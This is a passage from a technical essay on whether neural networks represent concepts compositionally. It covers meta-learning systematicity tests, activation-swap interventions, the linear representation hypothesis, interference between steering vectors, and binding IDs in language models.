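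They had tested Lake and Baroni's standard version, whose training included deliberate mistakes, but having learned to make mistakes doesn't seem to explain the model's result. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found that the same language gave between 37 and 42 per cent in all three released versions, including one trained only on correct answers.

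Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version trained only on correct answers and found that small changes to a query could ruin its performance. Suppose "surround" puts the left-hand colour on both sides of the right-hand one, "after" swaps what stands on either side of it, and "thrice" repeats a colour three times. Then "red surround blue after blue thrice" should give three blues followed by red, blue, red. In languages where the network answered "blue surround blue after blue thrice" correctly, it often got this query wrong. Across all the ways of assigning words to colours, it gave the intended answer 46 per cent of the time. The rate was 62 per cent when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow, though the choice of colour should make no difference. They also retrained the network without any operations whose output had length four. It then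 could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, though its training still included shorter and longer repetitions.

The most damaging result comes from Willkomm and colleagues, because everything in their test lies within the range of the training. They gave examples of two operations to their own copy of the network. One operation, f, reverses the order of its arguments, and the other, g, keeps it. They then asked the network to apply f, g and f in a chain. They also tested each half of the problem separately, supplying the correct result of the inner half before asking for the outer one. The network got both halves right in 98.8 per cent of cases but never got the whole chain right. It made no errors on chains of three f's, so length was not the obstacle. On the mixed chain, 80.5 per cent of its answers were those that three applications of f would give.

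A classical machine that could do both halves of a task could also do the whole. Lake and Baroni could add mixed chains to the training, but Willkomm and colleagues reply that this would only give the network one more practised pattern, and it still couldn't derive the pattern from its parts.

These experiments show that the network is not systematic, but not that it is less systematic than people, because nobody has given people the same tests, as Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge. It would be surprising if people who had learned to repeat a colour three times and five times couldn't repeat it four times. But the original participants made mistakes on about a fifth of the queries, and we don't know how they would do on the mixed chains.

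### What tests of language models can settle

All of this concerns small networks and toy languages. Russin and colleagues suggest that ordinary language-model training may work as a kind of meta-learning, because it also teaches a network to learn tasks from examples in its input. They think modern networks have plausibly escaped the first half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, the charge that networks cannot match human behaviour. The early evidence was mixed, and Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4 scored only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task.

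Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025, giving it each prompt three times. It accepted "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts", which has one "glarts" too many to be a sentence. From a list of sentences, it rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones and 3 of the 5 that Murphy and colleagues consider grammatical. One of those three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which they defend because Saul might be a pet offered as a prize, though many people would probably reject it too. Newer models have long since surpassed o3-mini-high, and a few dozen prompts could not establish a claim as strong as the title's about what any model represents.

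In 2026, a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years, so it can't have memorized the answer. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* takes such results as support for the old connectionist view that both people and networks reason by trained intuition and use symbols mainly as external tools, such as written equations. It adds that adults who have just learned something new may follow the systematic pattern only 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

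Success on behavioural tests shows how well a network can handle new combinations of ideas, but not whether it represents those ideas as parts. More such tests would not help much. To test for strong systematicity, a researcher has to know which words appeared in which positions during training, and nobody outside the developer can check this for a large language model. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong behavioural systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves. For the models that people steer, internal representations provide better evidence.

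### Decoding a part and swapping it

Millière and Buckner set two conditions for saying that an activation represents something. It must carry information about that thing, and the network must use that information. In their example, a model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has to track that "keys" is plural, despite the singular noun in between. To test the first condition, a researcher can train a probe to read from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural, and check it on new sentences. Testing the second requires an intervention. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number and the model became worse at choosing the verb.

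The model's mistakes provide a further check. Suppose it writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If it has represented the subject as plural, the probe should output "plural", and changing only the part of the activation that encodes the subject's number to "singular" should correct the verb. If the probe already outputs "singular", the mistake arose somewhere else.

Erasing a part shows that the network needs it. A better test of composition is to take the part from one run and put it into another, and the tensor products of the previous section show what should happen. There, "John loves Mary" was a grid with the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). Let Sue be (0, 1), and take the agent from a second run, on "Sue loves Bill":

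```
John loves Mary  −  John ⊗ agent  +  Sue ⊗ agent  =  Sue loves Mary
    4  −2              1   1            0   0            3  −3
    3   1              2   2            1   1            2   0
```

Reading the new grid with the agent role gives (0, 2), which is twice Sue. Reading it with the patient role still gives (6, 2), which is twice Mary. Lowering all four numbers by 1 has therefore changed only the agent. Lowering only the left-hand column by 1 would have moved the agent halfway from John to Sue, and it would also have changed the patient.

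In a trained network, researchers don't know the roles in advance. They have to propose a component, such as the projection of the residual stream onto certain directions at one layer, copy its value from one run to the other, and run the later layers. If the component represents the agent, the model should answer that Sue does the loving and that Mary is loved. If the network stored each sentence as an unanalysed whole, there would be no reason to expect this answer. The swap might have no effect, produce nonsense, or replace Mary with Bill as well.

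Causal abstraction, a framework that Millière and Buckner summarize, generalizes the idea. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the behaviour and matches each of its variables to some part of the network's state. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always lead to the same result. In practice the match is usually approximate, and sometimes the network uses rules of thumb that no simple algorithm describes.

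### Can superposed parts be causes?

A successful swap is strong evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that constituents spread over the same units cannot cause anything. If changing only the agent changes exactly the answers that depend on the agent, then the agent affects what the network does, by the test scientists ordinarily use to identify causes.

A swap can succeed without showing this. The intervention may put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, and the later layers may then produce the expected answer through a computation they don't normally perform. Willkomm and colleagues warn that an intervention can work without revealing the mechanism the model actually uses. One safeguard is to run the network on "Sue loves Mary" and check that the spliced activation resembles the natural one. Anyone who searches through enough directions will also find one that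 works on the sentences used in the search, so the component has to work on other sentences too, with other names and verbs, and preferably in questions that use the agent differently.

A failed swap is harder to interpret, since the researcher may have picked the wrong component. Even a completely successful swap doesn't explain why systematicity should hold as a law. It can establish that this network uses a component to represent the agent in these sentences, but not that any network with the same design and training would have to.

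### Composition without classical symbols

Millière and Buckner think the interventions so far support a middle position. In one study they cite, transformers trained on an artificial task learned to track which value belongs to which variable, using their vector space as a kind of addressable memory. In another, researchers worked out the algorithm a transformer used to handle new combinations, and found separate attention heads for broadcasting positions and for fetching a function's arguments. There is similar evidence of binding in real language models. They conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with a hidden compositional structure, even though nobody designed that structure in. They leave open whether this amounts to a classical architecture, but if it doesn't, networks have a way out of the dilemma.

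The sceptics reply that finding a mechanism for one task does not show that a network has a grammar. Willkomm and colleagues would count it as the strongest evidence if researchers recovered an explicit grammar from a network's internal states and showed that it accounts for the network's answers. So far researchers have found only circuits for single tasks. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer trained on taxi journeys through Manhattan. It was excellent at predicting the next turn, but the street map implicit in its predictions included impossible roads, and far fewer of its routes were valid when researchers forced it to make a detour. Woydt and colleagues go further, arguing that a network needs symbolic representations to apply rules consistently, though they count the circuits others have found in language models as a step in that direction.

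The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Millière and Buckner have good evidence that trained networks contain parts and use them, and the sceptics have good evidence that a network can handle each part of a problem and still fail on the whole. Steering a model doesn't require a law of systematicity. It requires only that the part exists in that particular model and that later layers go on using it when it occurs in new combinations. The network that could do both halves of a chain but never the whole is a reason not to assume that they will.

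## Are concepts stored as directions that add up?

Steering assumes that each concept has a direction in activation space and that the network combines concepts by adding these directions. This is the simplest account of how a network builds representations from parts. The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013, researchers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector for gender separated both pairs. The general claim that networks represent concepts as directions is now known as the linear representation hypothesis. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), 447 new papers used the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022, and a large share of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify probes and steering vectors.

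### Strong and weak versions

The hypothesis has a strong version, that every concept a network uses has its own direction, and a weak version, that only some do. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have found several. The weak version seems impossible to refute because, as Lee and colleagues complain, its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the concept wasn't one of the "some". It is also of little use to an engineer who wants to know whether honesty has a direction in one particular model.

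Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one concept at a time and specifying the model, layer and data. These details can reverse the result. In one study they describe, researchers probed a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for whether the disc was "mine" or "yours" reached 99 per cent. In another study, two language models represented the relation between countries and their capitals linearly, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives. Relations tended to be linear when their pairs often occurred together in the training data.

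The hypothesis also has two halves, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate. One half is that each concept lies along a line. The other is that an activation is a sum of a few concepts:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each a is a concept direction, and each z measures how strongly that concept is present. For any given text, most of the z's are zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from the same formula and addresses a problem raised earlier about tensor products, that the same numbers can be split into parts in more than one way. If texts combine the concepts in enough different ways, any shorter list of directions that still reproduces every activation must use at least twice as many directions for some text. So there can be a reason to prefer one split, but only if activations are sums of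 this kind.

### Reading, changing and adding

Discussions of the hypothesis often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a linear probe can read a concept from the activations. The second is that changing the activations along the concept's direction changes the model's behaviour. The third and strongest is that the directions for different concepts add without interaction, so that an honesty vector has the same effect whatever other concepts are present, and doesn't affect them.

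A linear probe can detect a concept even if the network has no separate representation of it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a network with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape. A probe could detect "red" by summing the activations of the neurons for red circles, red squares and red triangles. Adding the probe's direction would activate all of these neurons at once, and it would not turn a blue circle into a red one.

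Evidence that a vector changes its target behaviour doesn't establish additivity either, since the experiment may not have measured any other behaviour.

### When would steering have no side effects?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out an exact answer for the last step of a language model. At that step each word y in the vocabulary has a vector u(y), and the word's probability is proportional to exp(h·u(y)), where h is the final activation. The log odds of one word over another are therefore a dot product:

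log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

Adding αv to h changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by α times v·(u(queen) − u(king)), and the log odds of "King" over "king" by α times v·(u(King) − u(king)). Steering towards the female word without affecting capitalization therefore requires a v whose dot product is positive with u(queen) − u(king) and zero with u(King) − u(king).

Park and colleagues generalize this. They define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same, as gender does between "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and language are separable, since French has both "roi" and "reine", but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once. A concept has a direction if the vector differences for all its word pairs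 point the same way. They prove that if v has a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept separable from the target, adding v changes the odds within the target pairs and leaves the odds within all the other pairs unchanged.

Adding the gender direction may not change gender alone. Suppose that in two dimensions the gender direction is (1, 0) and the capitalization direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) raises the log odds of both the female word and the capitalized word by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log odds of the female word by 1 and leaves those of the capitalized word unchanged.

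The causal inner product is a general way to find vectors like (1, −1). It replaces the ordinary dot product with x·My, where M is a matrix chosen to make all causally separable concepts perpendicular. In the example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It turns the capitalization direction (1, 1) into (0, 1), whose dot product with the gender direction (1, 0) is zero, so the two directions are perpendicular under the causal inner product. M also turns the gender direction into the steering vector (1, −1). If concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product, multiplying any concept's direction by M gives a vector that steers that concept without changing the odds for the others.

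Nobody can list every concept in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Park and colleagues estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's word vectors. They assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly chosen word is French should not help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman.

They tested the account on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, such as verb tense, gender and translation. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between word pairs lined up much better than those between random pairs. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. When they steered the continuation of "Long live the" from male towards female, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but "King" did not. At the highest steering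 strength, the five most likely words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

The near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't occur. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, and a transformation like M can make them more so. The steering results are more persuasive because steering could have changed the odds of "King" over "king" but didn't.

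But probabilities can change even when the odds within each pair stay constant. Suppose "He is my" continues with "father", "mother" or "friend" with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If steering makes "father" six times less likely relative to the other two, the probabilities become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. This makes "mother" as likely as "father", but it also doubles the probability of "friend", which has nothing to do with gender. In a follow-up, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. Steering from "maintain" towards "maintains" raised the probability of the unrelated word "to" along the way. To counter this, they steered in small steps and recomputed the direction from the current probabilities at each step. Simple addition did fairly well for several concepts when the vector was a difference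 in mean activations, as in contrastive activation addition, although the ranking of unrelated words could still shift.

Both papers concern the final layer, where activations turn directly into word probabilities, but engineers usually steer at earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Nobody has proved that the guarantee still holds when there are nonlinear layers between the steered layer and the final one.

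### Angles depend on the choice of coordinates

Park and colleagues had to choose an inner product because training doesn't determine one for the final layer. Stretching the word vectors along some axis and shrinking the activations to match leaves every probability the same. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue more broadly that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects: a displacement that an engineer adds, a probe, a term in a sum, or a subspace. To state one of these claims fully, a researcher has to say which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. A group action describes such a set of changes.

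Whether two steering vectors are perpendicular can depend on the coordinates used for the activations, but a steering vector's effect on a probe's reading does not. Suppose an engineer doubled the first coordinate of every activation and halved the weights applied to it, so that the network still computed the same thing. The steering vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Probes have to change in the opposite way to steering vectors, so the probe (1, 0) would become (0.5, 0), and its dot product with the first steering vector would still be 1.

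Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular trained network are facts about that network, but add that researchers would have to find the same angles across training runs before attributing them to anything more general. The problem is also less severe in the residual stream, because the angle-changing transformation they analyse in most detail acts inside attention heads and leaves the stream unchanged.

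Yao and colleagues are less convincing about refusal. A 2024 study induced refusal by adding a difference-in-means vector and removed refusal by projecting out the same vector. Yao and colleagues object that the two results concern different objects, because addition uses the vector's length and projection uses only its direction. Both tests still concern the same line, because a vector determines its own direction. Their point about length matters more when someone combines vectors. Contrastive activation addition and the earlier single-pair method scale their vectors differently, so giving one vector of each kind a multiplier of 1 does not give them equal weight.

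### How much interference to expect

Once the coordinates are fixed, the size of the side effect follows in one line. Let a and b be unit vectors for two concepts, with cosine c, and suppose that a probe reads the second concept with the dot product b·h. Adding αa gives

b · (h + αa) = b·h + αc

so the reading of b shifts by αc.

If the directions are unrelated, their cosine c is small. The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one behaves like a single coordinate of the random vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. With d = 1,000, that is about 0.032. If we add ten unrelated vectors, each with strength α, their effects on an eleventh concept partly cancel, and the total is typically about √10 × 0.032α, or 0.1α. Even if all ten effects were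 0.032α in size and had the same sign, the total would be only 0.32α.

Related concepts interfere with each other more. If c = 0.3, a single vector shifts the other concept's reading by 0.3α. That is three times the typical combined effect of the ten unrelated vectors, and matching it would take about 90 unrelated vectors. There is also no reason to expect the effects of related concepts to cancel. Ten vectors that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same concept would shift its reading by 3α, three times as much as steering towards that concept directly. The behaviours that safety engineers want to steer, such as honesty, flattery and refusal, are clearly related in meaning, so the measured cosines between their vectors matter more than the number of dimensions.

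The cosine between two concepts' vectors can also mislead, because reading the concepts separately depends on the overlap between one concept's vector and the vector used to read the other, called its probe. Smolensky's overlapping roles, for example, could still be read exactly with the right probes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a network's concept directions could all be nearly parallel and still be readable this way. But if every direction and probe has a length close to 1, the directions for different concepts must be nearly perpendicular.

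### Composition and superposition compete

Small overlaps make superposition possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Garg and colleagues' bound for random directions implies that 10,000 dimensions have room for about 70 billion directions, with the cosine between any two below 0.1.

The error can grow with the number of concepts present at once. If ten are present and each contributes an overlap of almost 0.1 with the same sign, the total error approaches 1, as large as the reading a concept gives when it is present. To keep the worst-case error fixed as the number of active concepts, k, grows, the maximum cosine between directions has to shrink, and the number of dimensions has to grow roughly as k². Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement with linear probes can use far fewer dimensions. With nonlinear decoding, the number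 of dimensions needed is only about k times a logarithmic factor.

Olah describes a trade-off between two uses of a distributed code, which spreads each item over many neurons. With four colours and four shapes, giving every combination its own neuron takes 16 neurons. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so it takes 8 and can represent an unfamiliar combination without a new neuron. A dense code, which Olah calls maximal superposition, gives each of the 16 combinations its own pattern over only 4 neurons, just as four binary digits can encode 16 numbers. But in the dense code, a linear probe can't pick out most of the colours or shapes, and the patterns for two red things need not have anything in common.

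Both strategies use up the same capacity. In Olah's account, m binary neurons can hold only about m features if the features must combine freely, but exponentially many items if the items never combine. Real networks can mix the two strategies because most concepts rarely occur together, which leaves unused regions of the space for storing other things.

This is a reason to be cautious about combining steering vectors. Training doesn't push a network to represent two concepts separately if they hardly ever occur together. If an engineer adds the vectors for two such concepts, the resulting activation might lie in a region that the network uses for another purpose. This is an inference from the theory and has to be tested for each pair of vectors.

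### Does generalization require addition?

So far, addition has been an assumption about networks. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, try to derive it. They ask what must be true of a network's representations if the network handles new combinations of familiar concepts correctly. They describe each image by a tuple, a list with one value for each concept, such as (red, square, large). An encoder turns the image into a vector, and a separate linear readout for each concept recovers its value. They require three things of the readouts:

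- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, some region of the space produces exactly that combination of readings.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted subset of the combinations are correct on all of them.
- **Stability:** training on a different permitted subset gives the same probabilities for every image.

The proof applies to concepts with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. The permitted subsets either contain just over half of all combinations or consist of one combination plus those that differ from it in a single concept. Under these conditions, every representation is a sum of one vector per concept. The change vector for each concept (for example, the vector for "red" minus the one for "blue") is also perpendicular to the change vector for any other concept.

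A case with two concepts shows why sums alone aren't enough. Suppose the encoder places four images at these points:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Red | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |

Going from blue to red always adds (2, 0), and going from circle to square always adds (0, 1). With enough training, gradient descent places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. A colour readout trained on any three of the images therefore has the vertical line x = 1 as its boundary, and it classifies the fourth image correctly.

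If we move the squares to the right, so that the blue one is at (1, 1) and the red one at (3, 1), the representation is still a sum, because going from circle to square adds (1, 1) for either colour. But the colour and shape changes are no longer perpendicular, and whether the readout generalizes now depends on which image is missing from the training set. If it is the blue square, the boundary is still x = 1, which passes through the blue square's position. If it is the red square, the boundary is the slanted line x − y = 1, and the readout classifies all four images correctly.

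Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that sums of perpendicular components are sufficient for this kind of generalization. They show that a network needs at least as many dimensions as it has freely combinable concepts, however many values each concept has, which agrees with Olah's estimate for features that must combine freely. The theorem also satisfies the requirement set by Yao and colleagues, because gradient descent places boundaries using ordinary distance, which determines which angles matter.

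Uselis and colleagues examined three families of trained image encoders. CLIP and SigLIP learn from captioned pictures, and DINO learns from pictures alone. They estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging over all images with that value, then measured how much of the variation between images sums of these vectors explained, counting only variation that the readouts could use. The sums explained 40 to 60 per cent of it in the trained encoders, compared with 12 to 42 per cent in an untrained one. Change vectors for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained encoders and 0.32 in the untrained one.

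They then trained readouts on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. Encoders whose representations were closer to sums did better on all three main datasets. This is a correlation across encoders, and a better encoder might score higher on both measures for some other reason.

The theorem assumes perfect and perfectly stable generalization, which real networks don't achieve, so it can't show that they represent concepts by adding. The measurements suggest that sums explain about half of the structure in these encoders' representations. If representations were perfect sums, Smolensky's subtraction would give the same vector for coffee whether it was paired with a can, a tree or a man. Sums would explain nothing if no concept made a consistent contribution.

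The cosines also affect the earlier calculation. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would have cosines of about 0.05 or less, and even the trained encoders have higher cosines than that. At a cosine of 0.1, adding ten vectors would shift another concept's reading by about 0.3α if the cosines' signs varied, and by α if the signs were all the same.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

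Some concepts do not fit on a line. Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for irreducible multidimensional features, which no rotation of coordinates can divide into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Their example of a reducible feature is latitude and longitude, which would split into two independent features. The days of the week did not split, and in both models they lie in order around a circle, as do the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

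Steering with a fixed vector doesn't work when concepts are arranged in a circle. Suppose the four seasons are arranged this way, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Going from spring to summer adds (−1, 1), but going from autumn to winter adds the opposite, (1, −1). No single vector moves every season to the next, so an engineer would have to rotate the activation.

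The circles refute the strong version of the hypothesis but not the idea that concepts add. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is still a sum, in which some terms occupy a plane or a larger subspace instead of a line. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) studies the same circle in Llama-3.1-8B and supports this in one respect, since time and weekday behave much like separate parts. In sentences that combined a clock time with a day, the time varied almost perpendicularly to the plane of the weekdays. Moving the activation around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it along the part of the time direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one or two hours.

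But Gupta and colleagues found that the circle consists of seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around it at a constant speed, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Steering that works like this has thresholds, so half the strength might do almost nothing and slightly more might change the answer completely. Two vectors that are each too weak to change the answer alone could cross a threshold together, even if the vectors add perfectly.

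### What a list of concepts leaves out

Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a tuple of concepts can't capture how attributes bind to objects or how objects relate in space. Their opening example contrasts a picture of a cat on a person, which is common, with one of a person on a cat, which is rare. A good encoder should detect a cat and a person in both, and adding perpendicular directions for the two concepts would allow that. But a plain sum would be the same for both pictures, just as it would be for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

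A red square beside a blue circle has the same colors and shapes as a blue square beside a red circle. The wasteful code, with one neuron for every combination of color and shape, distinguishes the two scenes because each activates different neurons. The compositional code generalizes much better, but it can't distinguish them because both activate the same four neurons.

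## How do language models keep track of which property belongs to which thing?

The binding problem arises for any network that represents a scene as a plain sum of its features. Let red be the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), blue (0, 1, 0, 0), square (0, 0, 1, 0) and circle (0, 0, 0, 1). A red square beside a blue circle adds up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does a blue square beside a red circle.

The problem also limits what steering could do in such a network. Subtracting red and adding blue gives (0, 2, 1, 1), a scene in which both objects are blue. No steering vector would make the objects swap colours, because the sum is the same before and after the swap.

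A language model that reads where Alice and Bob live can usually name Bob's city, so it must have some way of tracking who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, point out that the model can't retrieve this from its weights, as it would a fact learned in training. Its activations must therefore contain the link between Bob and his city.

### Separate positions and shared tags

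A transformer doesn't have to squeeze a scene into one vector, because every token has its own residual stream. This alone doesn't solve the problem. When someone asks what colour the square is, the model still has to work out which of the two colour tokens goes with it. One solution is to add a tag to each token's vector, with the same tag for things that belong together:

| Token | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
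|---|---|---|
| First colour | red + t₀ | blue + t₀ |
| First shape | square + t₀ | square + t₀ |
| Second colour | blue + t₁ | red + t₁ |
| Second shape | circle + t₁ | circle + t₁ |

To find the colour of the square, the model looks for a colour with the tag t₀. The two columns still have the same sum, so adding the four vectors together would make the tags useless. Smolensky's tensor products avoid this problem by multiplying fillers and roles, but a transformer can use addition as long as it keeps the tokens separate.

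CLIP, one of the image encoders from the previous section, is more exposed to the problem. It compares one vector for the whole picture with one vector for the caption, so it has no separate positions at that stage. The part of the picture's vector that is a sum of concept vectors is the same for both scenes, so anything that distinguishes them must be in the rest of the vector. As one would expect, models of this kind are well known for accepting captions that mention the right objects and colours in the wrong pairs.

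### Binding IDs and the swap experiment

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that language models use tags like these, which they call binding IDs. Most of their experiments used the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Asked about Bob, the model should answer "Bangkok". In their account, the activation at each name or country is a sum of two parts:

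activation at name k = vector for the name + name tag k

activation at country k = vector for the country + country tag k

The tags depend only on k, the pair's place in the text, not on the pair's contents. A name and its country have different tag vectors, but the model treats them as matching.

If this is right, replacing the activation at "France" with the activation at the first country of another text should change the model's answer about Alice to that country and leave its answer about Bob unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt found that it did. They also tested whether the model was simply using token positions. The LLaMA models apply position information inside each attention layer, so a researcher can change a token's apparent position without altering its residual stream. Swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob barely changed the answers. Giving a country a later apparent position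 made the model somewhat more likely to choose it, whoever the question was about.

The most direct test changed the tags themselves. Feng and Steinhardt took the activation at the second country in one text, subtracted the activation at the first country in another, and averaged the result over 500 samples. Since the countries varied, their own vectors should cancel and leave the difference between the two tags. They added this difference to the first country and subtracted it from the second, which should make Alice and Bob exchange homes. They did the same with the names. The share of answers that matched the original text was as follows:

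| Question about | No change | Country tags swapped | Name tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. These results are hard to explain unless the model uses the tags, because if the first swap had only damaged the activations, a second swap would not have restored the answers.

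The difference between tags is a difference-in-means vector, built in much the same way as a steering vector. An ordinary steering vector strengthens a property, but adding this vector at one token and subtracting it at another leaves France and Thailand unchanged and changes only which person the model links to each country.

Tags taken from one kind of sentence also work in other kinds. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts with three pairs and measured accuracy. It was 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.80 with tags from sentences about people's favourite foods, 0.71 with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, and about 0.3 with random vectors. The tags also worked when the text listed both names before both countries, so the model wasn't just matching words within a clause. Every sufficiently large model in the two families they studied used binding IDs, and the swaps were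 more reliable in larger models.

Tags that are close together can cause errors. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly the same tag, a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance.

Feng and Steinhardt also found a different mechanism, which they call direct binding, in a multiple-choice task where a model has to connect each letter with its option, for example C with "Negative". A fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model stored the letter in the residual stream at the end of the option's text. Copying the activations of just the last two tokens of that text from another prompt, where "Negative" had the letter A, changed nearly all the answers, though the two tokens were the same in both prompts. An engineer can't assume that a model will use tags in one task just because it used them in another.

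### Reading who did what

An ordinary probe can detect that a text mentions Laos and Peru, but not who lives in which. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) combines such probes with the tags to extract whole statements, such as "Alice lives in Laos". Linear probes first find the names, countries, occupations and foods in a text. For each country, occupation or food, the method then picks the name whose tag matches best.

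It is hard to tell which tags match, because a name's tag and a country's tag are different vectors. Feng and colleagues started with a text about two people and moved both tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they shifted one name in a direction x and its country in a direction y, with opposite shifts for the other pair. If the model gave the right answers again, x and y were matching tags. To avoid trying every pair of directions, they computed a matrix of second derivatives, which shows how the probability of a right answer changes with x and y together. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the tags, even for a third person who was not in the texts used to find those dimensions.

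They trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. On new sentences of this kind, the method recovered all six facts in 97 per cent of texts. The figure fell to 55 per cent when GPT-3.5 rewrote the sentences as short stories, and to 26 per cent when it translated the stories into Spanish. Asking the model directly gave 100 per cent on the template sentences, 93 per cent on the stories and 40 per cent on the Spanish translations. Because one missed fact counts as a failure, much of the loss in Spanish may come from the food probe, which found the right foods in only 58 per cent of texts. A bigger limitation is that the matching score did not clearly separate the second person from the third in texts with three people.

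The probes are more accurate than the model's answers when something makes the model answer wrongly. Telling the model to always answer the opposite reduced its score on the template sentences from 100 to 7 per cent, while the probes stayed at 98. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the text correctly but answers questions about it wrongly. This is not very surprising, because a model has to represent the right answer to avoid it. Their test of gender bias is more informative. In texts that stated each person's gender, the probes made fewer stereotyped mistakes than the model's answers, but still made some. Part of the bias was therefore already in the binding, and correcting only the model's answers would not have removed it.

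### Place in a list as a tag

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) examined what the tags contain. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven boxes and their contents. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the activations at the box labels. At layer 8, they found a direction that ordered the activations by each box's place in the list.

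They then moved the activation of the first box along this direction. In one list, the first three boxes held the coffee, the stone and the map. One step along the direction made the model answer that the first box contained the stone, and two steps gave the map. Three steps also gave the map, and four gave the contents of the fifth box, skipping the fourth. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within a range or jump over one.

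This arrangement should work well for short lists and badly for long ones, because a longer list puts more positions on the same line, which makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on all nine models and the full set of ten tasks on two models. They found that a model can look up a fact by its place in the list, by the word in the question, or by a pointer that leads straight to the answer.

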